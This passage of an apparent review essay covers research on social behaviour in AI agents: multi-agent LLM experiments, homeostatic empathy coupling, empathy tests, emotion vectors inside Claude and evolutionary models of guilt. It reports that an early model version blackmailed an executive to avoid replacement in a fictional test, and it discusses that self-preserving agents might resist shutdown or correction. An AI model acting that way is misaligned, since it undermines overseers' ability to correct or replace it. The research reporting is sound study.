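A language model with fixed weights and an empty memory must behave as it did in the first baseline, apart from random variation. It is more useful to vary what the agent keeps from the interaction, such as the whole transcript, a short summary or nothing. An experimenter could also give the transcript to a fresh copy that had not interacted with anyone. If that copy behaved in the same way, the behaviour would depend on a record of interaction and would not require taking part. Zheng and colleagues' agents also had fixed weights, so the shift in their answers must have depended on text kept from earlier rounds.

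A bias that appears to persist also needs checking. Chen's agents kept favouring their own group after they could no longer see the labels, which earlier work had interpreted as a lasting bias. However, the agents could still see each other's names and had been using them to recognise individuals from their records. When the same candidates appeared under new names, favouritism fell to about zero on 14 of the 15 OpenAI models.

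### An invented example with two models

Comparisons are most useful when they change both the model and the agents it interacts with. For example, an experimenter could measure how often each of two models helps another agent, with and without a shared message board.

| | Without the board | With the board | Effect of the board |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model A** | 20% | 60% | 40 points |
| **Model B** | 70% | 72% | 2 points |

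A researcher would conclude that helping comes mainly from interaction if they tested only model A, but from design if they tested only model B. The average of the two effects, 21 points, greatly understates the board's effect on A and greatly overstates its effect on B.

The two effects differ by 40 − 2 = 38 points, which is the joint effect of model and setting. Comparing the models first gives the same number. B helps 50 points more often than A without the board and 12 points more often with it, and 50 − 12 = 38. Statisticians call this an "interaction effect", meaning that the effect of one factor depends on another. The term doesn't imply that agents talk to each other.

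With a joint effect this large, nobody can say what percentage of the helping is due to design and what percentage to interaction. A helps much more when it has the board, while B helps often either way. If only design mattered, the board would change neither row, and if only the setting mattered, the two rows would be identical.

The experimenter would still need to find out why the board affects A. A might only be using it to learn who needs help. If so, a list of needs compiled by the experimenter, with no agents posting, should work just as well. The number of trials also matters, because if each percentage came from 50 decisions, the 2-point effect on B would be a single decision.

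### Why mutual influence complicates cause and effect

Ferrarotti and colleagues set out formally what happens when every agent affects the others. Each agent *i* has an internal state *h*, which changes from one round to the next. Two functions determine the change:

*h*ᵢ(*t* + 1) = *f*ᵢ( *e*ᵢ(*t* + 1), *d*ᵢ(*t* + 1) )

( *d*₁(*t* + 1), …, *d*ₙ(*t* + 1) ) = *φ*ₜ( *h*₁(*t*), …, *h*ₙ(*t*) )

In the first line, *e* is what the agent observes of its environment and *d* is the social information that reaches it, including messages and a record of what it and others did. Each agent has its own function *f*, which turns these into a new state. In the second line, *φ* takes the current states of all agents and determines what each will receive. A public message board and a private channel between two agents would be different versions of *φ*.

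Suppose Ada and Ben are agents that exchange messages. Ada's state in round 1 affects what Ben receives, and so affects Ben's state in round 2. That affects what Ada receives in round 3. By then, Ada's behaviour depends on how both agents work and on the channel between them. Replacing Ben with a different model can therefore change what Ada does, even if Ada's design stays the same.

The five steps change different parts of this system. A solo baseline removes the social information *d*. Changing the agent's company alters the other agents' functions or the channel *φ*. Swapping the model replaces the agent's own function *f*, and a lesion test removes part of it. Returning the agent to isolation removes *d* again and tests what its state *h* has retained.

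Mutual influence is a problem for ordinary experiments, which usually assume that treating one subject does not affect another. That assumption is reasonable for a blood-pressure pill but not for a vaccine, which can also protect people who did not receive it. Statisticians call this interference, and interacting agents are very prone to it.

Suppose an experimenter tells half the agents in a group to share. Those agents help in 50% of cases, and the others begin to reciprocate, helping in 45%. Comparing the two halves suggests that the instruction adds only 5 percentage points. But in a separate group where no agent received the instruction, agents help in just 15% of cases. In the first group, the instruction also affected the agents who didn't receive it, through their partners.

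The usual solution is to apply the treatment to whole groups and compare them with other groups. Each group then counts as one observation, however many agents it contains. Zheng and colleagues estimate that counting their eight agents as separate observations could overstate the effective sample size by a factor of up to 1.91. Ten groups of eight agents provide better evidence than one group of eighty, because a single early accident can influence every agent in the large group.

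Ferrarotti and colleagues point out that, with software, researchers can replay an interaction and change one part of it to approximate what would otherwise have happened. Chen did something similar by writing several continuations of the same agents' first ten rounds. An agent could be betrayed by its own group in one continuation and have an uneventful time in another, which would be impossible to arrange for a human subject.

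Replay is only a partial remedy. A language model may answer differently the second time even if nothing has changed, so the experimenter has to repeat the unaltered version as well. Scripted continuations avoid some of this variation, but they prevent the other agents from responding.

The framework is a proposal and does not include measurements of how much person and situation each contribute. Ferrarotti and colleagues report an objection from La Malfa and colleagues, who argue that language models lack native social behaviour and that groups of them miss essential features of a multi-agent system. Ferrarotti and colleagues reply that the framework applies however developers build or train the agents. This is true of the equations, but they are equally compatible with a group in which social information hardly affects any agent, so experiments are needed to test whether it has an effect.

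### Riedl's test for coordination beyond the sum of the members

Comparing agents' average behaviour alone and in groups can miss coordination, because the average may stay the same while group members take on complementary roles. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) presents a statistical test for such coordination, based on information theory, the mathematics of how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another.

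The important concept is synergy, which is information that several sources provide only in combination. For example, if switches at both ends of a corridor can each turn the same light on or off, the position of one switch is not enough to tell whether the light is on, even for someone who knows the wiring and could tell from both. In a group of agents, synergy means that their combined behaviour predicts what happens next in a way that no individual's behaviour does.

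Riedl had groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents play a guessing game. In each round, every agent chose a whole number from 0 to 50, and the ten numbers had to add up to a hidden target. The agents could not communicate, see each other's guesses or find out the group's size. They learned only whether the total was too high or too low.

The game penalizes agents for all behaving alike. If the target is 124 and all ten agents guess 12, the total is 120, which is too low. If they all then move to 13, the total is 130, which is too high. Identical agents could alternate between these guesses forever. The group can succeed if six agents guess 12 and four guess 13, but no agent knows which number to choose.

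Each of the three conditions had 200 groups. Agents in the plain condition received only the game instructions. In the persona condition, each agent also had a fictional identity, such as a quantum computing engineer who likes classical music. In the third condition, agents had personas and were also told to think about what the others might guess and how to complement them.

One of the tests compares the group with its members:

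*S* = *I*(*V* now; *V* next) − the sum over all agents of *I*(*X* now; *V* next)

Here *V* is the group's error (its total minus the target). *X* is the gap between one agent's guess and an equal share of the target, and *I* is the information that the first quantity gives about the second. A positive *S* means that the group's present error predicts its next error better than the agents' separate contributions do when added together. The measure is conservative in that, if all ten agents carry the same information, the formula subtracts it ten times, so *S* can be negative even when there is some synergy.

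Small samples can produce apparent synergy by chance, so Riedl compared the results with shuffled versions of the same data. Some shuffles mixed up which agent had made which guess, and others disrupted the order of the rounds.

Only about 3.5% of individual groups passed the usual threshold for significance on this test, no more than chance would produce, so the evidence comes from pooling the groups. After correction against the shuffled data, *S* was typically above zero in all three conditions, though the evidence was weakest for groups given the extra instruction to think about others. A related test on pairs of agents found significant synergy in 37% of plain groups, 44% of persona groups and 18% of groups with the extra instruction.

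The instruction to think about one another had its clearest effect on how well the outputs of three agents together predicted the group's next error. They predicted it no better than chance in the plain and persona conditions, but clearly better with this instruction. However, three agents' outputs predicted the error barely better than the best pair's. Riedl interprets this as agents aligning with the shared feedback without combining in more complex ways. Agents also differed from each other more consistently when they had personas, and more consistently still with the extra instruction.

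Some of the results depend on the method. When Riedl sorted the guesses into three categories instead of two, the test on pairs gave contradictory results for the groups with the extra instruction. Those groups were the only ones to pass a stricter comparison with simulated agents that did not coordinate, but they clearly failed under a simpler correction for trends over time. The three conditions did not differ significantly in how often groups found the target. Synergy alone did not predict success, but groups did better when they also had redundancy, meaning that their members shared overlapping information.

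The choice of model made a large difference. Groups built on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, solved the game in at most 14% of cases, and most of them kept swinging between too high and too low. Groups built on three stronger models succeeded in 51% to 75% of cases.

These findings fit the mixed account best. The coordination is a property of the group and depends on feedback that its members produce together. But the instruction that made the groups more predictable was part of each agent's individual design and asked the agent to complement the others, so the pattern was not entirely spontaneous. Riedl does not claim that the groups outperform a single agent or that synergy implies human-like thinking. The measure also does not depend on what the agents are coordinating to do, so a group that worked together to conceal a fault could score as highly as one that worked to report it.

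## Empathy built into single agents

The strongest evidence for individual design comes from small simulated agents. An experimenter can specify such an agent completely, change one line of its code and run the same interaction again. Developers don't write a language model's social behaviour line by line, so researchers have to test the model or examine its internal workings, and the results are harder to interpret.

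### An agent that has to stay in balance

Living things keep their temperature, blood sugar and other internal quantities within a range that allows them to survive. Biologists call this homeostasis. A programmer can give a learning agent a crude version of it. The agent has an internal variable, such as energy, and a preferred value for that variable, called the set point. A number called the drive, *D*, measures how far the variable is from its set point. The agent earns reward when *D* falls:

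reward = *β* × ( *D* before − *D* after )

Here *β* is a constant that sets the scale. A hungry agent that eats lowers *D* and earns a positive reward. If it goes without food, *D* rises and the reward is negative.

Homeostatic coupling adds the partner's deficit to the agent's own:

*D* = *D* of the agent + *w* × *D* of the partner

The weight *w* works as it does in the prisoner's dilemma, but applies to a deficit instead of a score. If *w* is 0, the partner's hunger has no effect on the agent's reward. If *w* is 0.5, a fall in the partner's drive gives the agent half as much reward as an equal fall in its own drive.

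### Seeing a partner's need and sharing it

Yoshida and Man (2024), in *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality*, compared agents with and without this coupling. Their 2025 paper repeated the comparison and added another experiment.

The simplest task is modeled on studies in which capuchin monkeys shared food through a mesh. One agent, the possessor, has food and at each step can eat it or pass it to its partner, which can only receive. Each agent's energy is either high or low. An agent with high energy has a 10% chance of dropping to low at each step, and it stays low until it gets food. The episode ends if either agent spends ten steps in a row at low energy.

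In this task, the drive *D* is about 0.05 when energy is high and 3.00 when it is low, so a meal lowers a hungry agent's drive by about 2.94. If the possessor's energy is high and the partner's is low, passing the food carries a 10% risk that the possessor's own energy drops, an expected rise in drive of about 0.29. Without coupling, the possessor gets nothing in return, so it should eat. With *w* at 0.5, feeding the partner also gives the possessor a reward of half of 2.94, or 1.47, so passing becomes the better choice. If both agents are hungry, eating is worth 2.94 and passing 1.47, so even a coupled possessor should feed itself first. This calculation covers only one step, whereas the trained agents also took later rewards into account.

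Yoshida and Man trained four versions of the possessor, 20 times each. The first responded only to its own energy and rarely passed food. The second could also see its partner's energy, which made almost no difference. The third had the coupling but could not see its partner's energy. It passed food often, whether or not the partner needed it, and kept both agents alive for long periods. The fourth had the coupling and could see its partner's energy, and it passed food more selectively, when the partner's energy was low. Only the coupling gave the agent a reason to help, and seeing the partner's energy improved the timing of that help.

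The same pattern appeared in two harder settings. In one, the possessor had to fetch food from one end of a five-square track and carry it to a partner trapped at the other end. In the other, both agents moved freely around a field. An agent could not move if its energy fell too low, and small random accidents could also immobilise it. It then needed the other agent to bring it food. In one recorded sequence, a coupled agent collected food and took it to its stranded partner, which started moving again.

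In the field, each agent had a selfish reason to keep the other alive, because it might need rescuing later. Yet agents without coupling did not learn to help. This counts against the idea that mutual dependence is enough to produce helping, but the test was weak. Each agent had a 1 in 2,000 chance of an accident at each step, or about 5% over 100 steps, and the learning method discounted a reward 100 steps away to about a third of its immediate value. Self-interested agents might have learned to help if accidents had been more common or if distant rewards had counted for more.

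### Learning to read a partner's expressions

In these experiments, the simulation gave each agent its partner's true internal state, which no animal has access to. Yoshida and Man therefore added outward expressions in 2025. The same fixed function turned each agent's energy into five numbers that its partner could observe, roughly like a facial expression. The possessor learned a decoder that reversed this function and applied the decoder to its partner's expressions.

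The table shows the average number of steps the pair survived on the track. An "untrained" decoder keeps its random starting values.

| Possessor | Trained decoder | Untrained decoder |
|---|---|---|
| **Sees the partner's decoded state, no coupling** | 342 | 295 |
| **Coupling only** | 2,147 | 1,628 |
| **Both** | 2,812 | 1,182 |

Pairs with coupling survived longer when the possessor had learned to read expressions. The improvement is clearest in the last row, since the margins of error in the middle row overlap. Without coupling, reading the partner accurately had almost no effect. For unexplained reasons, even an untrained decoder, which gave the agent a distorted picture of its partner, led to some helping on the track, though not in the simpler food-sharing task.

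This last step depends on interaction only to a limited extent. The agent responds to a signal that another agent displays, but its decoder learned entirely from its own states and expressions, so in principle an agent could acquire the skill alone. The partner on the track also never answered or changed its behaviour.

### Sanyal's test with the learning removed

A trained network is hard to inspect, so it can be unclear why it helps its partner. Sanyal (2026), in *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation*, built a smaller agent that follows hand-written rules and does not learn. It predicts how each action would change its own internal state and picks the one with the best predicted score. The score has no separate term for the partner's welfare. The partner's distress (how far its energy is below the set point) can affect the choice only by being multiplied by a coupling strength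 *λ* (the counterpart of *w*) and added to the agent's own distress.

In the first task, an agent with an energy of 0.55 has one piece of food and a partner with an energy of 0.20. If the agent eats the food, it ends with 0.79 and the partner with 0.19. If it passes the food, it ends with 0.54 and the partner with 0.44. The food adds 0.25 to the energy of whichever agent gets it.

Sanyal calculated that the agent eats when *λ* is below about 0.91 and passes the food when it is above. For the agent to pass the food, the partner's distress has to count for nearly as much as its own, perhaps because the food adds the same amount of energy to either of them. The table shows how the score for passing differs from the score for eating, first without coupling and then at *λ* = 0.95, just above that threshold.

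| Part of the score | No coupling | Coupling of 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| **Valence (how good the state is)** | −0.500 | −0.100 |
| **Arousal (how agitated it is)** | +0.150 | +0.208 |
| **Remaining distress** | −0.050 | −0.031 |
| **Passing minus eating** | −0.400 | +0.077 |

Most of the change comes from valence. Without coupling, giving up the food makes the agent's predicted state much worse. With coupling, the partner's relief offsets most of that loss, and a calmer predicted state then makes giving up the food the preferred choice.

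The second task required planning. The agent started in the middle of a corridor, with food at the left end, the partner at the right end and a hazard in between. Without coupling, the agent fetched the food and ate it. With coupling, it carried the food the length of the corridor and gave it to the partner at step nine. The agent finished with an energy of 0.605 instead of 0.745, and the partner finished with 0.27 instead of 0.02.

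Sanyal then tested three lesions on the coupled agents. A sham lesion, which left the coupling working as a control, did not affect helping. Switching off the coupling ended helping in both tasks, as did a "shuffled-partner" lesion, which kept the coupling but fed it an incorrect value for the partner's energy. The agents therefore needed both the coupling and accurate information about their partner to help.

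Whether the agent helped also depended on what Sanyal calls metabolic load, which he varied by changing how quickly the agents used energy and how much they gained from food. At low load, the agent helped at every tested coupling strength from 0.25 upwards, but at medium and high load it never helped, even with a coupling of 1. The same design can therefore look caring in an easy environment and indifferent in a harsh one, which is a reason to test an agent in different environments before calling it unempathetic. The corridor's lower threshold does not contradict the figure of 0.91, because the two tasks differ in layout, length and energy costs.

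Sanyal's simulation contains no randomness, and each condition gave the same result under all 64 settings, so the runs amount to one exact demonstration per condition. The finding that seeing the partner's state has no effect is less informative here than in Yoshida and Man's work, because when *λ* is 0 the information cannot affect the agent's choice. Sanyal acknowledges this and accepts that observation might lead to helping in richer systems.

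Sanyal claims that another agent's need changes this agent's behaviour only when that need enters this agent's self-regulation. This satisfies the functional part of affective empathy, though Sanyal declines to call the behaviour empathy or altruism and makes no claim about consciousness or moral status.

### Why some researchers want vulnerable machines

Kingson Man, who later worked with Yoshida, and the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio set out the proposal behind these experiments in *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019). They noted that engineers usually define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, without asking whose goals these are. In their view, an intelligent agent should have its own goal of preserving itself, as organisms do. Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level* explains that, in this proposal, feelings signal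 that something needs repair and push a living thing back towards a state in which it can survive. A robot would need to monitor its own condition to have anything similar. Man and Damasio hoped that soft robotics could supply suitable bodies and that deep learning could help connect what a robot senses to its internal state.

*The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues, including Damasio, 2025) extends the proposal from self-preservation to care for others. An agent that can suffer permanent damage has to keep its future options open. Other agents can enlarge those options by cooperating or reduce them by competing, so over a long enough period the agent often benefits from keeping them in good condition. Christov-Moore and colleagues add that such an agent has no fixed boundary between itself and the world, so it may come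 to treat a partner it can predict and rely on as part of what it has to maintain.

This argument gives interaction a larger role than the coupling experiments do, because the agent would come to care about others by dealing with them. The evidence for that step is thin. Christov-Moore and colleagues cite Yoshida and Man's results, but the uncoupled agents in those experiments were also vulnerable and mortal, and they let their partners starve. In the coupled agents, the experimenters had built in the concern for the partner. Christov-Moore and colleagues also mention an "agent-and-pet" simulation, in which an agent gave up some of its freedom of action to let another agent move around more. It had no explicit goal of helping, only a drive to keep a wide range of possible futures open. But it did so when its designers included the pet's states among those it represented, which is itself a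 form of coupling.

Self-preservation also carries risks. Christov-Moore and colleagues acknowledge that an agent with a drive to persist might resist being shut down or corrected, though they think a powerful agent with no stake in the world could be more dangerous. Lim and Yalçin worry that an agent able to feel distress might try to eliminate the source, which could be the person seeking its empathy. This is especially relevant to coupled agents, because part of their distress comes from their partner. People who find another's suffering hard to bear sometimes help and sometimes look away. The simulated agents had no action that would cut off the partner's signal, so they could relieve the distress it caused only by feeding the partner.

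### Does the coupling assume the answer?

A critic could say that these experiments demonstrate very little, because the researchers wrote helping into the reward. As a description of Yoshida and Man's agents, this is accurate. Putting the coupled drive into the reward formula gives:

reward = *β* × ( fall in the agent's own *D* + *w* × fall in the partner's *D* )

The agent earns reward when its partner gets food, so it is no surprise that it learns to provide some.

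Sanyal replies that coupling is different from a social bonus. The partner's distress disturbs his agent's internal state before the agent starts to plan, and the score refers only to that state. He also points out that helping stops when he cuts the connection, but this does not answer the critic, because removing an ordinary bonus for the partner's welfare would also stop the helping. His first point is stronger, because a bonus would affect only how the agent ranks its actions, whereas coupled distress also changes the agent's arousal and its estimate of its own energy. The two designs should therefore behave differently in some situations, such as when the partner is in distress and the agent cannot help. An experiment of that kind would test Sanyal's distinction more directly than the lesions do.

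Even if the critic is right, the experiments show that, in these small worlds, building in coupling is enough to make agents help a partner at a sacrifice to themselves and plan how to deliver that help. The uncoupled agents gave no such help, although they had accurate knowledge of their partner's need. People can also inherit concern for others from evolution, and nobody concludes that it is fake because it was there from the start.

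The objection does limit what the experiments can show about the origins of empathy. They show what happens once an agent gives some weight, *w*, to its partner's welfare, but the researchers chose that weight. To find out whether interaction could produce it, an experimenter could start a population with *w* at zero, let it vary slightly between agents and across generations, and see whether it rises when agents depend on one another. If it did, the agents would help because of a component in each of them that a history of interaction had produced.

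### Empathy tests for language models

Most language models have no energy level or set point, so researchers have borrowed tests from human psychology. *Heartificial Intelligence* (Williams and Rosman, 2025) tested eleven models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, between June and November 2024. Each test took place in a new chat with no other agent present, so any ability it revealed came from the model's own design.

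One test of cognitive empathy uses short stories about white lies, double bluffs, misunderstandings and persuasion. Those three models scored 4 out of 4 in every category. The humans tested were children, and the best group, eight-year-olds in Britain, averaged about 2.5. The result therefore does not show that the models understand such stories better than adults do.

The task in a second test is to identify the emotion a situation is likely to cause. This test allows a fairer comparison with people. GPT-4o answered 80% of the questions correctly, against 71% for psychology students in Sydney. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 73% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 71%, about the same as the students. Scores varied much more for reading emotion from pictures of eyes. GPT-4o averaged 83% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 40%, while master's students in Milan averaged 67%. The difference between GPT-4o and the students was not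 statistically significant.

Williams and Rosman measured affective empathy with the Toronto Empathy Questionnaire, which asks people to rate their own emotional responses to others. GPT-4o scored 14, the highest of the eleven models, and five models scored zero. Undergraduates in an earlier study averaged about 44.6.

The questions about stories and situations provide better evidence than the questionnaire because they have right answers. A high score shows that the model can work them out or has seen something close to them in training. The questionnaire relies on respondents to describe themselves accurately. A model trained to deny having feelings will get a low score however it treats people, and different training could raise the score without making the model any kinder. Scores of exactly zero look more like a standard denial than a measure of empathy.

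Williams and Rosman acknowledge that self-report is a disputed measure of affective empathy even in humans, but they still attribute the low scores to a lack of genuine emotional experience. The questionnaire cannot establish that cause. Their results support only the narrower conclusion that some 2024 models could identify emotions about as well as students without any contact with other agents. The homeostatic experiments give reason not to assume that agents with this ability will tend to help.

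### Emotion concepts inside a model

Looking inside a model avoids some of the problems with asking it questions. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, made by their employer, Anthropic. They had the model write short stories in which a character felt one of 171 emotions, then recorded the network's internal activity as it processed the stories. For each emotion, they averaged this activity and subtracted the average across all emotions. They call the remaining pattern an emotion vector.

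The vectors responded to meaning as well as to emotional words. In one test, a user reported feeling great after taking a painkiller and asked for help getting more. The "terrified" vector was more active when the dose in the message was 8,000 milligrams instead of 1,000. The user sounded equally cheerful in both versions, so the model was not simply copying the user's mood.

The clearest link to empathy appears just before the model replies. Sofroniew and colleagues compared activity at the end of a user's message with activity at the marker that opens the model's answer. They used eight messages, including one from someone who had just lost a job and one from someone complaining about a useless response. For all eight, the "loving" vector was more active at the start of the answer. Overall, emotion activity at the end of the message correlated only weakly with activity at the start of the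 answer (0.11, where 1 is a perfect match). Activity at the start of the answer predicted the tone of what followed much better, with a correlation of 0.87.

The model also had one set of representations for the current speaker's emotions and a nearly unrelated set for the other speaker's. Neither set was specific to the user or the AI assistant, and the model used the same sets for a dialogue between two invented people. It could presumably use them in a conversation with another AI agent too, but that alone would not show whether one language model cares for another.

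Sofroniew and colleagues tested whether the vectors affect behaviour by artificially strengthening or weakening them. This technique, called steering, is like a lesion test that works in both directions. Strengthening "blissful" while the model read about an activity made it more likely to choose that activity, and strengthening "hostile" made it less likely. They also steered an early, unreleased version of the model in a fictional test where it could avoid replacement by blackmailing an executive. According to Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a plain-language summary of the research, this version blackmailed the executive 22% of the time without steering. Strengthening "desperate" raised the rate and strengthening "calm" lowered it.

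This is better evidence than a questionnaire because it connects an internal state to the model's behavior instead of relying on self-reports. But it does not show what the coupled agents have, which is a lasting energy variable that they must regulate and that a partner's deficit disturbs for as long as the deficit continues. Sofroniew and colleagues looked for a lasting emotional state in Claude and did not find convincing evidence of one. The vectors mostly reflect whichever emotion matters for the next stretch of text, although the model can recover what a character was feeling from earlier text. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) therefore treats the findings as evidence of emotion concepts, not of complete artificial emotions. Sofroniew and colleagues use the term "functional emotions" and say that these do not imply subjective experience.

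The vectors come from individual design, if design includes training. Anthropic reports that the model acquires them in pre-training and that later training changes when they become active. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, later training strengthened "broody" and "reflective" responses and weakened "enthusiastic" ones. The model didn't need contact with other AI agents to acquire the vectors, but human interaction contributed to the design because the human writing used in pre-training records how people treat one another. A closer counterpart to Sanyal's lesions would be to suppress the "loving" vector while a model decides whether to give up something it needs for another agent. If the model then helped less but could still say what the other agent needed, the vector would have a role similar to the coupling's.

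## Guilt, punishment and accountability in simulated populations

The coupling experiments could not show whether a population would come to favour concern for others on its own. Researchers have used evolutionary models to study that question for guilt. A modeller writes several kinds of agent, some capable of guilt and some not, and lets them play against one another. Agents that do badly tend to copy those that do well, so some kinds spread and others die out.

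### Guilt as a counter and a cost

In *Social Manifestation of Guilt Leads to Stable Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems*, Pereira, Lenaerts and colleagues (2017) gave every agent a guilt level, *g*, and a guilt threshold, *G*. The level starts at 0 and rises by 1 each time the agent does something it classes as wrong, which here means defecting in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Once the level reaches the threshold, the agent can relieve its guilt by apologising or punishing itself. Either way, it loses *γ* points each time it lowers the level by 1. The partner gains no points from an apology, which serves only as an honest signal of guilt.

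Most of the analysis concerns two extremes. An agent with an infinite threshold never registers guilt and never pays. An agent with a threshold of 0 pays as soon as it defects. Whether it then changes its behaviour is a separate trait. Four strategies matter, and they are easier to follow with names than with the letter codes in the paper:

- Cooperators always cooperate.
- Defectors always defect and never register guilt.
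- Repenters defect at first, pay the guilt cost and then cooperate.
- Unreformed payers pay the guilt cost but go on defecting.

A fifth strategy, a cooperator capable of guilt, behaves exactly like an ordinary cooperator because it never defects.

Nothing in such a model represents a feeling. *When It's Good to Feel Bad*, which presents a related model of guilt and apology, acknowledges that evolutionary game theory has only players, strategies and payoffs, but argues that the models can still help us understand people. If a behaviour is advantageous in some environment, and guilt causes that behaviour in humans, then selection should favour guilt there. This inference does not apply to machines, because a programmer can write the behaviour without the feeling.

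### How a strategy spreads

Each agent's success is its average score per round. From time to time, an agent A compares its own score, *f* of A, with the score of another agent, *f* of B. It copies B's strategy with probability

*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*β* × (*f* of B − *f* of A)))

The constant *β* sets how strongly the difference in scores affects copying. At 0, A copies B half the time, whatever their scores. Pereira and colleagues set it to 1, so A copies B 50% of the time if they do equally well, and about 73% of the time if B earns one point more per round. Agents also occasionally switch to a random strategy, which lets new strategies enter the population.

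If such switches are rare, the 100 agents nearly always all use the same strategy, because a new strategy either dies out or takes over before the next one appears. Of two strategies, the one that would score better in a population split evenly between them has the advantage. Game theorists call that strategy risk-dominant.

### A repenter meets a defector

In the game that Pereira and colleagues analysed in most detail, each pair plays ten rounds. In each round, both players get 1 point if they both cooperate and 0 if they both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 points and the cooperator loses 1. This example uses a guilt cost of 1.1, one of the values they tested.

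In the first model, a repenter registers guilt about its own defection whatever its partner does. When it meets a defector, both get 0 in the first round. The repenter then loses 1.1 points for its guilt and cooperates for nine rounds, losing 1 point in each, so it finishes with −10.1. The defector gains 2 points in each of those rounds and finishes with 18. Two repenters also get 0 in the first round and lose 1.1 points each, but they then earn 1 point a round for nine rounds and finish with 7.9 each.

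In the second model, a repenter registers guilt only if its partner cooperated or visibly took a penalty for defecting. A defector neither cooperates nor takes a penalty, so a repenter paired with one keeps defecting and takes no penalty either. The table gives each strategy's total over ten rounds.

| | Guilt regardless of the partner | Guilt that depends on the partner |
|---|---|---|
| **Repenter against defector** | −10.1 | 0 |
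| **Defector against repenter** | 18 | 0 |
| **Repenter against repenter** | 7.9 | 7.9 |
| **Defector against defector** | 0 | 0 |

In an evenly split population under the first model, a repenter averages about −1.1 points over ten rounds and a defector averages 9. The gap is about 1 point a round, so a repenter that compares itself with a defector will copy it 73% of the time. Defectors exploit repenters at any positive guilt cost. Under the second model, the repenter averages 3.95 and the defector 0, and a defector copies a repenter about 60% of the time.

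The second kind of guilt works only if the guilt penalty is neither too small nor too large. If it is too small, unreformed players, who accept the penalty but keep defecting, can exploit repenters, who start cooperating because the penalty looks like remorse. With a penalty of 0.5 points, an unreformed player makes 13 points from a repenter over ten rounds, even after taking the penalty in every round. With a penalty of 1.1, it makes only 7, and it does very badly against its own kind. A larger penalty therefore makes remorse harder to fake. But repenters take the penalty too, and at 9 points they would lose everything they gain from nine rounds of cooperation. In these two comparisons, repenters have the advantage when the penalty is between 1 and 9.

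The lower limit equals what an agent gives up by cooperating. In a simplified game where cooperating costs *c* and gives the partner a benefit *b*, Pereira and colleagues derived the general condition for a game of *Ω* rounds:

*c* < *γ* < (*Ω* − 1) × (*b* − *c*)

A longer game or more valuable cooperation raises the upper limit. A higher guilt threshold lowers it, because repenters defect for longer before cooperating. With a threshold of 5 in a ten-round game, the range shrinks to between 1 and 4.

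Repenters need more than an advantage over defectors in pairs to stay common, however. With these payoffs, they were the most frequent strategy only at guilt costs from about 1.0 to 1.5. At a cost of 1.1, the population spent about two thirds of its time as repenters. When the guilt cost is above 1, ordinary cooperators have a slight advantage over repenters because they never incur it. Higher guilt costs make it easier for cooperators to replace repenters. Once they have done so, defectors can return and exploit the cooperators.

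### The price of watching a partner

An agent whose guilt depends on its partner's must find out whether the partner has registered any. Cimpeanu, Pereira and Han (2025), in *The evolutionary advantage of guilt*, added a social cost, *γs*, for signalling one's own guilt and observing the partner's. They also let social and non-social guilt compete in the same population. Repenters and unreformed payers each came in a social version, which incurred *γs* and responded to the partner's guilt, and a non-social version, which did neither.

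Social repenters hold an advantage over defectors when *γ* + (*Ω* + 1) × *γs* < (*Ω* − 1) × (*b* − *c*). With ten rounds and the payoffs above, this becomes *γ* + 11*γs* < 9. If the guilt cost *γ* is 1.1, the social cost *γs* of watching a partner must be below about 0.72. The social cost has such a large effect because an agent facing a defector incurs it in every round without any benefit.

It also lets non-social repenters spread. Among other repenters, they behave the same way as social ones but don't lose any payoff by watching, so they tend to replace them. Defectors then exploit the non-social repenters, social repenters can invade the defectors, and the cycle repeats. When every agent could meet every other, Cimpeanu and colleagues found that social guilt became common only if watching reduced an agent's payoff very little, and did best when guilt reduced it by about as much as cooperating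 did. Non-social guilt did not evolve.

### What neighbours change

Real agents rarely deal with everyone, so Cimpeanu and colleagues placed 900 agents on a square grid where each one played with, and could copy, only its four nearest neighbours. With a benefit of 2 and a social cost of 0 or 0.1, social repenters dominated at guilt costs from about 1 to 8. In the mixed population, with the same payoffs and no social cost, repenters led only up to a guilt cost of about 1.5.

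The difference comes from clustering. An agent that copies a successful neighbour ends up next to another agent of the same kind. Repenters inside a cluster mostly meet each other and benefit from cooperating, while defectors can exploit only the repenters at the edge. On the grid, even some non-social repenters survived when the social cost was large enough to matter and the guilt cost was moderate.

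Non-social repenters did much better on scale-free networks, where most agents have few links and a few hubs have many. Cimpeanu and colleagues used 1,000 agents with four links on average. When the benefit of cooperation was 4, non-social repenters became fairly common at every tested combination of guilt and social cost. Cooperation was also more frequent than on the grid.

Some of this cooperation did not depend on guilt. On the grid, when the benefit was 4, plain cooperators dominated over a wide range of costs because clustering protected them too. Scale-free networks can also sustain some cooperation among agents without guilt. A high rate of cooperation in such a population is therefore poor evidence that its members are capable of guilt.

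The non-social repenter gives the clearest comparison between interaction and individual design. In every simulation it follows the same rule, which is to defect, take a penalty, and then cooperate. It disappears in a mixed population but thrives on a network with hubs. The rule is built into the individual agent, but its success depends on who the agent's neighbours are and what they do.

The models provide less evidence about where the mechanism came from, because the strategies were available from the start and the population only selected among them. Engineers can also build guilt directly into a system. Pereira and colleagues describe a 2009 proposal for battlefield robots in which a guilt value rises after each wrongful use of lethal force, whether a human operator or the robot recognises the mistake. When the value reaches a threshold, the robot can no longer use lethal force. This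 guilt does not have to spread through a population, and it works the same however other robots behave.

The evolutionary results become relevant again if something selects among installed designs. A firm that replaced its worst-earning negotiation agents with copies of its best would be roughly applying the copying rule. An agent that made amends regardless of how its partners behaved could then disappear for the same reason the repenters did in the first model, even though its designers wanted it to be conscientious.

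### Learning to enforce a rule, including a pointless one

A repenter punishes itself. In most human groups, people also punish others for wrongdoing, often when it did not harm the punisher. *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2020) used multi-agent reinforcement learning to study how a population could learn this kind of punishment.

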